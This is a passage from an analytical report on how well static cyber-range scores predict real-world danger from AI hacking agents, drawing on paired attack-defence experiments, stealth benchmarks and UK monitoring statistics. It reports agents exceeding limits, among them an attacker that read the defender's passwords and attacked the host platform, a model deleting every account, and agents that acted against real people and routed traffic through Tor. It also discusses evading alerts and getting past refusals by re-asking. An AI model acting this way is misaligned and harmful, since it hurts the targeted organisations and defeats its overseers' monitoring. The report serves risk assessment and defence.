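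The attacking agents broke in 13 times (28 percent), and the defending agents fixed at least one weakness 25 times (54 percent). Only 11 of the 46 defenders fixed a weakness and kept every service running, and only 7 did both and had no intruder. Defence looks clearly better than attack if fixing a weakness counts as success, but it did no better by either of the stricter standards. Defenders often broke things by changing settings unrelated to the weakness.

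Fixing a weakness did not reliably keep attackers out. They broke into 8 of the 25 machines on which the defender had fixed a weakness and 5 of the 21 others. Fixes may still help, because weaknesses that are easy for defenders to find are also easy for attackers to find, and some fixes came too late or addressed the wrong weakness. The contests had no undefended machines for comparison, so they can't show how much the defenders lowered the attackers' success.

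*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similar 20-minute matches between different models. Success rates were only 20 to 40 percent, and defence was weaker than attack. Such short matches probably understate what agents could do on either side.

AI agents were both the attackers and the defenders in these contests. Anthropic's *cyber competitions* describes events in which Claude defended a network against a human red team, often over several days. A company with a SOC would learn more from an experiment that tested an AI attacker against human defenders and also tested the same attacker on the same network without defenders. None of these experiments did this.

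### Commercial security software

The defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used open-source tools, but most companies rely on commercial products for automatic detection and response. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product, on a network of eight machines. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product made by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

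In early trials, the Microsoft software almost completely stopped the attack. It locked user accounts, isolated machines and interrupted attempts to steal passwords or move between computers, and in several consecutive runs the attacker achieved almost nothing. This was partly because alerts left over from previous runs had raised the machines' risk ratings, which made the software respond more aggressively. Prinos and Brush now clear the old alerts after each experiment so that the next attack starts against a network with no alert history.

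The same attacker on the same network can therefore face a very different d depending on what activity the software has recently monitored. The simple formula for the defended success rate leaves out such rises in d. A first-time intruder would face the lower d, so the near-empty results overstate the protection the software gives. They are still notable because a company that sells the attacker has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the defence worked.

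Other products may do far worse. Prinos and Brush cite a test in which Karantzas and Patsakis ran four simulated attack scenarios against eleven commercial products. Most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

### Defenders that are too good

Adding unrealistic defenders can replace an overestimate of the danger with an equally bad underestimate. In the previous section's invented example, using the static score made the estimate of total harm 2.9 times too high. If an analyst instead assumed that attacks on monitored targets never succeed, based on the zeros from the fully covered MHBench networks, the estimate would be 4.7 times too low.

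Blocking all traffic is the plainest example of an unrealistic defence. The contests give some idea of how much this problem matters, since 14 of the 25 defenders that fixed a weakness did not keep their services fully available. A range that scores only the attacker's progress counts such defenders as successes. A better test would include users who need the network and subtract points when the defender disrupts their work.

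Giving the defender administrator passwords and a map of the network is less of a distortion, since a real security team may have both. The half-hour head start is harder to judge. It is very short compared with the years a company has to secure its systems, but few companies change every password in the half hour before an intrusion. *Synthetic APTs* describes the head start as a best case for the defender and notes that the study did not test an attacker who was already inside the network when the defender arrived.

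The rules of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* protected the defender as well. When the attacker could not reach its targets, it sometimes attacked the platform that hosted the range or the defender's machine, so the researchers declared these off limits. In one run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, from a computer the two agents shared, so the researchers moved the agents to separate machines. Both changes make the experiment cleaner, but a real intruder can attack the security team's computers, and the results with a defender don't account for that.

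Defenders can also look too good because their alerts are too accurate. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a simulation of attack and defence steps in which each automated defender played 100 rounds against each type of attacker. When every alert was correct, two of the defenders did well by disabling the attacker's first machine almost at once, but shutting down a machine at every alert is only useful if almost every alert is real. When the rates of false alarms and missed attacks were each set to 1 percent, all the defenders did significantly worse.

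These tests also show that larger samples are feasible. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports 134 rounds of attack and defence, some with simulated users and some without. Experiments with language-model attackers are slower and more expensive to repeat, but even a handful of runs per arrangement would be much more informative than one.

### The size of the inflation and the effect of stronger attackers

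The paired experiments do not give one consistent figure for how much defenders reduce an attacker's success. Guarding one machine in 30 made almost no difference, while guarding all of them reduced the attacker's success to zero by means that no business could use. The enterprise range results are the most useful because the defender left the network running and there were several runs. Across both studies, six runs against an Opus 4.6 defender averaged 4.8 compromised machines, compared with 6 and 11 in the two undefended sessions. Six runs against alias2-mini averaged 10, which is no clear improvement on having no defender. These averages are rough because the runs varied in length and in the attacker's instructions and software.

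On that evidence, a competent AI defender on a badly configured network might roughly halve the number of machines an attacker takes over, and a weak one might not reduce it at all. Neither result provides a value for d at a company with human analysts.

No one has yet repeated the paired test with attackers of different strength. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried alias2-mini as an attacker, but it captured no flags on MHBench even without defenders, so adding defenders could not lower its score. Every defended run on their four networks used Opus 4.6, and newer models are now much more capable.

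Two results suggest that leaving out defenders will inflate estimates less as attackers improve. Much of the protection in these experiments came from hardening, which may stop one model but not its successor. In AISI's Zero Energy tests, hardening stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra. On the enterprise range, Opus 4.6 did better against the weaker of the two defenders, and a stronger attacker should gain similarly against an unchanged defender.

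The consulting firm Booz Allen had AI models attack a defended Windows network, and only Claude Mythos gained control of the domain, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. But without results for the same network undefended, Mythos may simply have been the best attacker either way. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also argues for faster investment in AI-driven defence and offence, where the firm has a commercial interest.

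Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defenders to keep pace because both sides can use the same models. That holds on a cyber range, where researchers can upgrade both agents on the same day. But a company with last year's defender would face this year's attacker, so leaving out defenders would inflate estimates of the danger it faces by less than tests with matched models suggest. The difference would be even greater if the newer attacker also set off fewer alerts. Opus 4.6 was told to be stealthy but set off so many alerts that the researchers think their results overstate how well defenders detect intruders.

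## Noisy agents and the missing penalty for being caught

On a static range, the alerts that Opus 4.6 set off would have carried no penalty. An agent there can scan every machine, guess passwords for hours and repeat failed steps until its budget runs out. If it eventually succeeds, the run counts in full, even if a security team would have shut it out in the first ten minutes. The score therefore does not measure noisiness, the amount of detectable activity an attacker produces for each step of progress.

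Two agents can both have a static score of 0.9 on the same network even if one needs 10 detectable actions to reach its objective and the other needs 200. If each action has a 1 percent chance of leading to effective intervention, the earlier formula gives them defended success rates of 0.81 and 0.12.

### Free retries

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls a target stateful if past attempts have lasting effects on it, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. If the target is non-stateful, the attacker can start again from the same position as often as they like, as when cracking a stolen password hash on their own computer.

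Being caught can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April. If its true success rate is 30 percent and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts and no penalty for failure would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time. If the first failure alerts the company, which then shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at about 30 percent.

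Wei and colleagues also count a target as non-stateful if many identical copies of it exist. This matters for criminals who don't mind which company they break into, because if one company catches them, they can try a similar one that has never heard of them. Leaving out the penalty for being caught therefore inflates estimates of the danger to a particular monitored company more than estimates of how many similar companies will be breached.

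An attacker who is caught can also lose something they need. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) describes an agent that was hunting for bugs with permission and found a working access key to a company's service. The agent then put the key in a file upload, which left a copy in the company's logs. Someone replaced the key within hours, whereas on a static range it would have kept working.

### Clean and messy successes

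Dawson and Wood turned incidents of this kind into 14 test tasks. In each task, an agent can get the flag either discreetly or recklessly. They ran eight models and had a panel of three language models judge whether each run had been discreet. Agents solved the task in 68.4 percent of the 771 runs, but solved it discreetly in only 43.8 percent of them. More than a third of the successful runs were not discreet.

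In one task, the agent had to demonstrate a flaw in a system for managing user accounts. Trinity Large Thinking, a model from the American company Arcee, created one throwaway account and received the flag. GPT-5.6 Sol got the flag by changing an existing administrator's account, then deleted all five accounts in the system. A company would probably notice that all its accounts had disappeared, but a score based only on the flag would be the same for both runs.

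| Model | Runs | Solved | Solved cleanly | Clean share of solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 92% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 47% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 59% | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 64% | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 41% | 35% | 85% |

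Kimi K3 solved the largest share of its runs, while Opus 4.8 solved the largest share cleanly. The top three models are so close on clean successes that luck could explain their order. Trinity and Nemotron stand out more clearly, since they solved fewer than half of their runs but were discreet in 85 percent of those they solved. Dawson and Wood suggest that some models' caution leads them to avoid difficult actions as well as reckless ones.

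The paper emphasises that no model solved more than 54 percent of its runs cleanly. That figure makes the models look clumsier than they were, because its denominator includes runs that never solved the task. Results also varied by task, from four tasks on which no model had a clean success to one on which every run by every model was clean.

These percentages can't stand in for n or d in the formula. The judges marked down some behaviour that might never raise an alarm, such as copying a password into a report, and no security software monitored the runs. The judges' unanimity in 88 percent of cases shows only that they were consistent. All three were models that also took the test, and no human experts checked their verdicts.

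### Noise as a product of the test

The instructions in StealthBench never mentioned stealth, because Dawson and Wood wanted to see what the agents would do by default. A noisy run is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could be stealthy if asked.

The test's software may have contributed to some of the noise. It stopped any command after 30 seconds, but some of the simulated services made an agent wait 60 seconds after too many requests. The clean solution did not require waiting, but Dawson and Wood acknowledge that once an agent had taken a wrong approach, the time limit made it awkward to wait and may have pushed the agent towards working around the request limit.

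*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gave agents much stronger reasons to be noisy. It tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Some networks had software that blocked or removed malicious files. Some had honeypots, which are decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch. In selected networks, an AI agent defended by responding to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

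The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed an average of 31.7 percent of the tasks on these networks. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they triggered honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that current agents can adapt to defences, but that operating with stealth and discipline is still an open challenge.

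The agents may also have been noisy because of their instructions. The prompt told them to "iterate aggressively" and to use as much of their 500-step budget as possible. It also told them that reaching many machines would usually score better than taking full control of one. The score counted only compromised machines, so an agent lost no points for touching a honeypot. Of the 156 machines, 113 were not on any planned attack path, so an agent that followed its instructions would waste many steps on them. A skilled human tester with the same instructions would probably have been noisy too.

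The simulated defender may have made noise costly on some of the networks, but without a paired test nobody can say how costly.

Some evidence suggests that asking agents to be stealthy is not enough to make them so. Opus 4.6 was noisy in the paired experiments despite instructions to be stealthy. Dawson and Wood report that agents made stealth mistakes in real security work "even when explicitly instructed otherwise", although StealthBench itself did not test this. In one run they examined, Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, by which it meant saving its remaining requests while it tried more ways around a request limit.

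However, none of these agents had been trained to avoid alerts, and none lost points for causing them. The results also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so they may be weak evidence of how well the strongest current models follow an instruction to avoid alerts.

Being quiet may also make an agent less capable. Suppose the agent with 200 detectable actions can cut them to 20, but only by giving up some effective approaches, so that its static score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Its success rate rises from 0.12 to 0.49 against the monitored network but falls by a third against an unmonitored target. An agent that is noisy on a static range may therefore be using a sensible approach for unmonitored targets, and an attacker could choose a quieter one for a monitored target.

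A few tests assess stealth as a separate skill. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes a test suite with a category of tasks on avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. *PentestJudge* (2025) uses language models to judge whether a penetration-testing agent achieved its goals and met requirements such as stealth and keeping systems stable.

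Testers could also install monitoring tools on a static range and record the alerts, even with nobody there to respond. With an estimate of d, they could then report two scores for the same agent and budget. The plain static score would be close to the most the agent could achieve on that network with defenders present, since defenders seldom help an attacker. The score discounted for the recorded alerts would be roughly the least a competent attacker could achieve with the agent, because such an attacker would make it quieter only if that improved the chances of success. With the invented numbers above, the two scores would be 0.9 and 0.12, and the quieter version of the agent would score 0.49.

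### One agent and two monitoring systems

The recorded alerts would also depend on which monitoring tools the testers installed. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to attack a copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. The copy held no real data and was separate from the live platform, but had identical detection systems and defences.

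The attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to reach data that the researcher should not have been able to see. One model succeeded for less than £150 in tokens by chaining five independent steps. This route let an ordinary user reach other users' data and running programs without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it, and they have since closed it.

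A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and ran a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

Noisiness therefore depends on both the agent and the monitoring it faces, so the n in the formula has no single value for a given attack. Here n was zero for the basic system and above zero for the advanced one. An organisation with only the basic system would have had no alert to act on, so its static score for this attack needs no discount. With the advanced system, the score needs some discount if someone investigates the alerts.

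The exercise can't show how large that discount should be. AISI does not report what share of the activity the advanced system flagged, whether the alerts came before the agent reached the data, or whether anyone would have responded in time. The agent also started with legitimate access, so it needed to take fewer suspicious actions than an outsider would have. But AISI doesn't mention instructing the agent to avoid detection, and a more careful attacker might have set off fewer alerts.

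How an agent looks for weaknesses also affects how much noise it makes. AISI's staff had a coding agent read the platform's source code, which creates no activity on the network under attack. This produced the largest number of serious-looking reports, but many of the problems turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit in practice. Most outsiders would not have the code, and an attacker who did would have to sort the real weaknesses from the false ones, perhaps by trying them on the live system, where monitoring tools could detect the attempts.

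### Practice before the attack

Even a test that recorded every alert would measure only the agent the testers had built. Wei and colleagues argue that such fixed tests miss improvements an attacker can make cheaply. An agent can usually tell whether a hack has succeeded, for example by trying a password, so it can learn from its own attempts without an expert's help. Attackers also have a strong financial reason to pay for those attempts.

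They tested the argument with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a freely available model, on 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58 percent of them on a single attempt. Wei and colleagues then tried five ways to improve it with no outside help:

- giving it more attempts;
- letting each attempt run for longer;
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure;
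- training it on its earlier successes;
- having the model redesign the sequence of steps that the agent follows.

The best method was to have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. For less than $36 of computing, this raised performance by more than 40 percent relative to the original, which implies a success rate above 81 percent. The exact gain may not carry over to a much stronger model or to a whole company network, but the result is still a good reason to distrust a low score from an agent that its testers did little to improve.

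The gain is less impressive against a network that reacts, because rewriting the instructions after each failure requires a target that lets the attacker start again. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at a stateful target, so most of the improvement has to happen beforehand. The methods that work in advance, training the model and redesigning the steps it follows, generally need more computing. A security team that prevents retries therefore rules out the way of improving the agent that takes the least computing.

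But an attacker might also use preparation to make an agent quieter. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can gather information about a target, imitate it on their own machines and practise there. In their experiments, they rewarded the agent only for solving the task, so they did not test whether practice would also reduce alerts.

Much depends on whether attackers can tell when a defender has noticed them. An attacker who steals a password knows at once that the step worked, but a security team can watch an intruder for some time without revealing it. On a practice network, attackers can see alerts from any monitoring product they have managed to install, but the network won't have the target's analysts or settings. Attackers will therefore probably find it easier to train an agent to avoid a common product's alerts than to avoid a good team's attention. Even the product may behave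 differently on the day, as Microsoft's did in the tests by Prinos and Brush.

The noise agents make in today's tests is therefore a poor guide to how noisy a well-prepared attacker would be, though it may be a better guide to careless criminals who use an agent without modifying it.

### Intrusions that nobody has noticed

Real attacks may be better evidence of how noisy agents are. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to a report on detecting such agents by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

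Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that the attackers divided the work into thousands of small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work to Anthropic. To the target organisations, they could have looked like a busy engineer's normal day. Only the whole sequence revealed the intrusion. A monitoring tool that judged each action separately would have had a very low d, however many actions the agent took.

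But the company that supplied the model detected this campaign. If an attacker runs an openly available model on their own computers, no such company is in a position to notice. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that sophisticated attacks of this kind may become possible, and that policymakers lack an empirical basis for judging the threat from offensive agents.

The known cases could be badly misleading. Suppose agents carry out 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders discover 80 of the noisy ones but only 5 of the quiet ones. Then 94 percent of the known intrusions would be noisy, although half of all intrusions were quiet. An analyst who relied on the known cases would conclude that agents are easy to detect and would discount static scores far too much.

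In the July 2026 tests, agents acted against real people in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network commonly used to disguise where traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, but doing so made its activity conspicuous to AISI.

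AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Planned exercises largely avoid this selection problem because the attackers record what they did. CISA could report that a federal agency had missed its red team, and AISI could identify what its basic alerting system had missed, only because they had such records. Repeating these exercises with AI agents on many real networks would give a much better estimate of d than a list of known attacks.

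Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend building honeypots specifically for AI agents, to collect data on how malicious ones behave in real conditions. Such data would have included the agents tested by Liu and colleagues, which triggered honeypots repeatedly, but not agents that left the decoys alone.

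## Cheap attacks on organisations that nobody is monitoring

A noisy AI agent runs little risk of being caught if nobody is monitoring the network it attacks. The main argument that people underestimate AI cyber danger builds on this point. AI makes each attempted break-in cheaper, so attackers can make more attempts, including against organisations that were never worth a skilled hacker's time. Many of these organisations have nobody watching their systems, so a score from a test without defenders needs little discount when applied to them. Discounting the score heavily for every target would therefore lead people to underestimate the number of breaches.

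There is good evidence that attempted attacks have become cheap and that many organisations have no monitoring. The evidence is weaker on how many extra attacks will follow and how much damage they will do.

### Novices, agents and the cost of an attempt

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, but many real targets are much easier than Zero Energy. RAND, an American research institute, has some evidence on the cost of attacking easier ones. In an earlier study, it gave people up to eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, including in cybersecurity. Help from the leading chatbots of August 2025 made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

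In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then ran the same challenges with Anthropic's Claude Code agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a program hung.

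Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. That is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving Claude Code to novices. The comparison also changed two things at once, since the agent had newer models than the people did and could run commands itself. The challenges were passive systems with known weaknesses, so the study did not test finding a victim or making money from one. The researchers themselves call for tests with active defenders, and point out that testing attack alone leaves out any help that AI gives to defence.

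In one case, an AI model found the progress another model had made on the same target and built on it, which saved time and money. The formula for total harm assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. But if a company never detects the first intruder, or cleans up only part of the damage, the second may get in faster and more cheaply. Even an attack that achieved little may make the next one easier on an unmonitored network, whereas a failed attack on a monitored network can alert the security team and make the next one harder.

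In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a sceptical review of Booz Allen's tests, Sanabria (2026) objects that benchmarks leave out costs and argues that even a five-figure bill might deter criminals. The bills in RAND's and AISI's tests were roughly 10 to 1,000 times smaller.

### Cheap models a few months behind

Criminals do not need the newest model either. They can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

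The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the result from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

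The price differences are large:

| Model | 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 and Opus cost $85, but these sums did not pay for the same work. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was already behind the leaders when it came out. Still, the open model is very cheap for attacks within its ability. On the short tasks that both models solved every time, which allow a fairer comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

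No supplier can ban an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately, and the models' own refusals are a weak substitute. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

If the same lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November 2026, attackers could download a model of similar ability between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating this way, because its measurements do not show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that began with Mythos Preview in April. But there are some signs that they are following. Sanabria reads the charts in the second edition of Booz Allen's index as showing that GLM-5.2 took control of the test network, but not reliably.

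### How many organisations have monitoring

The best official UK figures on monitoring are in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Only 32 percent of businesses and 19 percent of charities had used security monitoring tools in the year before the survey.

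The survey also has a looser measure, which counts any organisation that either uses such tools or does any monitoring of what its users do:

| | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any logging or monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% | 19% |
| External cyber security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% | 25% |
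| Policy of applying security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |

Even by the looser measure, 52 percent of businesses have no monitoring. DSIT's estimates imply that there are about 1.4 million businesses, so roughly 740,000 would be unmonitored. By the stricter measure, the number is closer to a million.

The overall figures are low largely because most businesses are very small. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, organisations with fewer than 50 employees make up the overwhelming majority of businesses and charities, and they typically employ no IT or security professional. Only 21 percent of micro businesses, those with fewer than ten staff, have a formal incident response plan. Rates also vary by sector. In finance and insurance 53 percent of businesses have a plan, as do 49 percent in information and communication.

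The share of organisations that could stop an intruder in time is probably lower than the share counted as monitored. An organisation counts as monitored if it has a monitoring tool, even if nobody reads the alerts or the tool covers only a few of its computers. Coverage that patchy gave almost no protection in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

An incident response plan doesn't guarantee a response either. Most organisations interviewed for the survey had some kind of plan, but few had tested it thoroughly. A manager at a large manufacturer said theirs was "not fully documented and has not been tested".

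Outside providers might fill some of the gap. 48 percent of businesses have one, including 44 percent of micro businesses and 64 percent of small ones. Some interviewees valued their provider because it could watch their systems and act at night, when their own staff could not. But the 48 percent includes both providers that run a security operations centre around the clock and providers that only look after the firewall.

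Monitoring at night matters because the newest agents are fast. An office that closes at 5.30 pm and reopens at 9 am is empty for 15.5 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so about half of its runs, if started at closing time, would have finished before staff returned. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which would fit into a weekend. An intruder therefore does not need to stay hidden for weeks. A company whose security staff work only office hours may be unmonitored for most of the week.

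Some organisations learn of an intrusion only from outsiders. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a possible intrusion, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Some organisations may have known already, and some signs may have been false.

Poor monitoring also distorts the crime figures. DSIT found that 69 percent of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42 percent of micro businesses. Large businesses probably attract more attacks, but they are also better at noticing them. DSIT warns that its figures leave out breaches and attacks that organisations failed to detect. The figures are therefore least reliable for organisations that nobody is monitoring.

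### Finding the unmonitored targets

An attacker usually can't tell from outside whether a company has a security operations centre (SOC), but can make a good guess from its size and sector, or from old software on its public servers. When attempts take little money or effort, the attacker can skip the guessing and attack everyone. Monitored organisations will tend to detect the intrusion and cut off access, so the access that remains will mostly be to unmonitored ones.

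The invented example earlier assumed that 80 percent of attempts hit unmonitored targets, which made the static score 1.2 times too high for the average target. The survey figures allow a similar estimate for attackers who choose businesses at random. With the same success rates of 0.9 without defenders and 0.27 with them, the static score would be 1.5 times too high if 52 percent of businesses are unmonitored, and 1.3 times too high if 68 percent are. So even if attackers made no effort to avoid defenders, the average target would not be much harder to attack than the static score suggests.

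This assumes that the target resembles the range in other ways. Sanabria thinks most compromised companies have flat, easily crossed Windows networks, which AISI's The Last Ones would model reasonably well. But a shop with three laptops and a cloud email account has no Windows domain to take over, and an attacker might need only one stolen password. A static score from a corporate network could be too high or too low for such a business, for reasons unrelated to defenders.

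The score is also weak evidence of how well the agents could break into a network, because AISI gave them access at the start. Breaking into an unmonitored organisation may not be very hard, though. Two thirds of businesses have no policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and fewer than half require a second form of identification, such as a code sent to a phone, to log in.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

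Attackers seem to have begun working this way. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents involving what it calls agentic offensive frameworks.

A framework of this kind is software that lets an AI model run ordinary hacking tools as an agent. Developers built these frameworks for authorised security testing, but attackers have reused them. Artex gets the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. The NCSC also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, though it expects the particular tools in use to change.

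The weaknesses were old ones. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, lists those in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026):

- passwords and keys that developers had accidentally published along with their code;
- mistakes in the files that set up cloud systems automatically;
- default passwords, or no login at all;
- flaws in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data.

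The agents used standard security tools and gave attackers speed and persistence at low cost, but no new technical ability. Costs were low because the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. An agent can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, and it tries every login and address it finds. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold that an agent or a person could use later.

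This fits the argument about cost and volume well, but it is weaker evidence about target selection. The NCSC learned of these incidents from organisations that had noticed them. The frameworks also produce a lot of traffic, which makes them easy to detect and recognise as AI, so some of the rise may come from defenders identifying attacks that they would once have attributed to people. Equally, the NCSC would have heard little about attacks on organisations with no monitoring, so the true rise could be larger. It gave no count that would help settle this. Attackers are also clearly not limiting themselves to easy targets such as neglected small businesses, since the European Commission was a target too.

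In its annual review, published three weeks earlier, the NCSC said that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to the agency's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). Constantin reports that the agency also rates two projections for 2028 as highly likely. One is that attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and the other is that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations.

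In a lecture in June, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The attacks that the NCSC described in November already look like an early version of this.

KBY Technologies reports that after GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Few businesses have a policy of installing them even within two weeks.

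### More patches than attacks

AI has made it easier to find flaws in software, but a sceptic can point out that the expected wave of attacks has been slow to arrive. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports Horne's examples from early November: large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers had fixed more than a thousand in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Yet experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

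Sanabria made a similar point in September about zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. He had seen no increase in their use. His explanation is that most criminals do not need new flaws, because flaws that are years old still work. There are isolated cases, however. ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey* describes a zero-day exploit that Google reported in May and believed an attacker had developed with AI.

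That explanation undermines the fear that AI will produce a flood of new exploits, but it supports the argument about unmonitored targets. If old flaws are enough, attackers can profit from cheap agents without finding anything new. It also explains how the NCSC could report on 3 November that there was no surge in exploitation to match the patches, and on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly. The patches fix newly discovered flaws, while the agents mostly used leaked passwords and bad settings.

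The totals don't show a clear rise either. Constantin reports that the NCSC's incident team supported victims in 337 cases in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 as nationally significant. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives the previous year's figures as 429 and 204. The agency may have changed how it selects or classifies cases, so the drop may not mean that the danger fell. The period also ended just before the rise that the agency reported in November.

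Other figures point the other way. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's annual study of breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent of cases, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Because this is a share of breaches, it could rise even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

None of these statistics is a good test of the argument, because they mostly cover the months before capable agents became cheap and mostly count attacks that someone noticed. The absence of a surge before September is a reason to doubt that attack numbers closely follow AI capability, but it is only weak evidence that they will stay flat.

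### Breaking in and getting paid

Sanabria also argues that attackers want easy money and will always take the quickest route to it. Breaking in is only part of that route, because a ransomware gang also has to work out what the victim can afford, negotiate, collect the payment and launder it. Many victims will not pay. In DSIT's survey, 49 percent of businesses had a rule against paying ransoms, and another 24 percent did not know their policy.

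Suppose a gang can handle 20 extortion cases a month, and AI agents increase its monthly break-ins from 20 to 200. The gang still extorts only 20 victims a month, so total harm does not rise tenfold.

However, the gang can now choose the most profitable 20 of its 200 break-ins, so the harm per victim would probably rise. It would also have a reason to favour larger organisations, which are more likely to have monitoring. A limit on getting paid would therefore weaken the argument by holding down the number of victims and by shifting attacks towards targets for which the static score is too high. The limit would matter less if AI could also handle the negotiation, or if the gang sold its spare access to other criminals.

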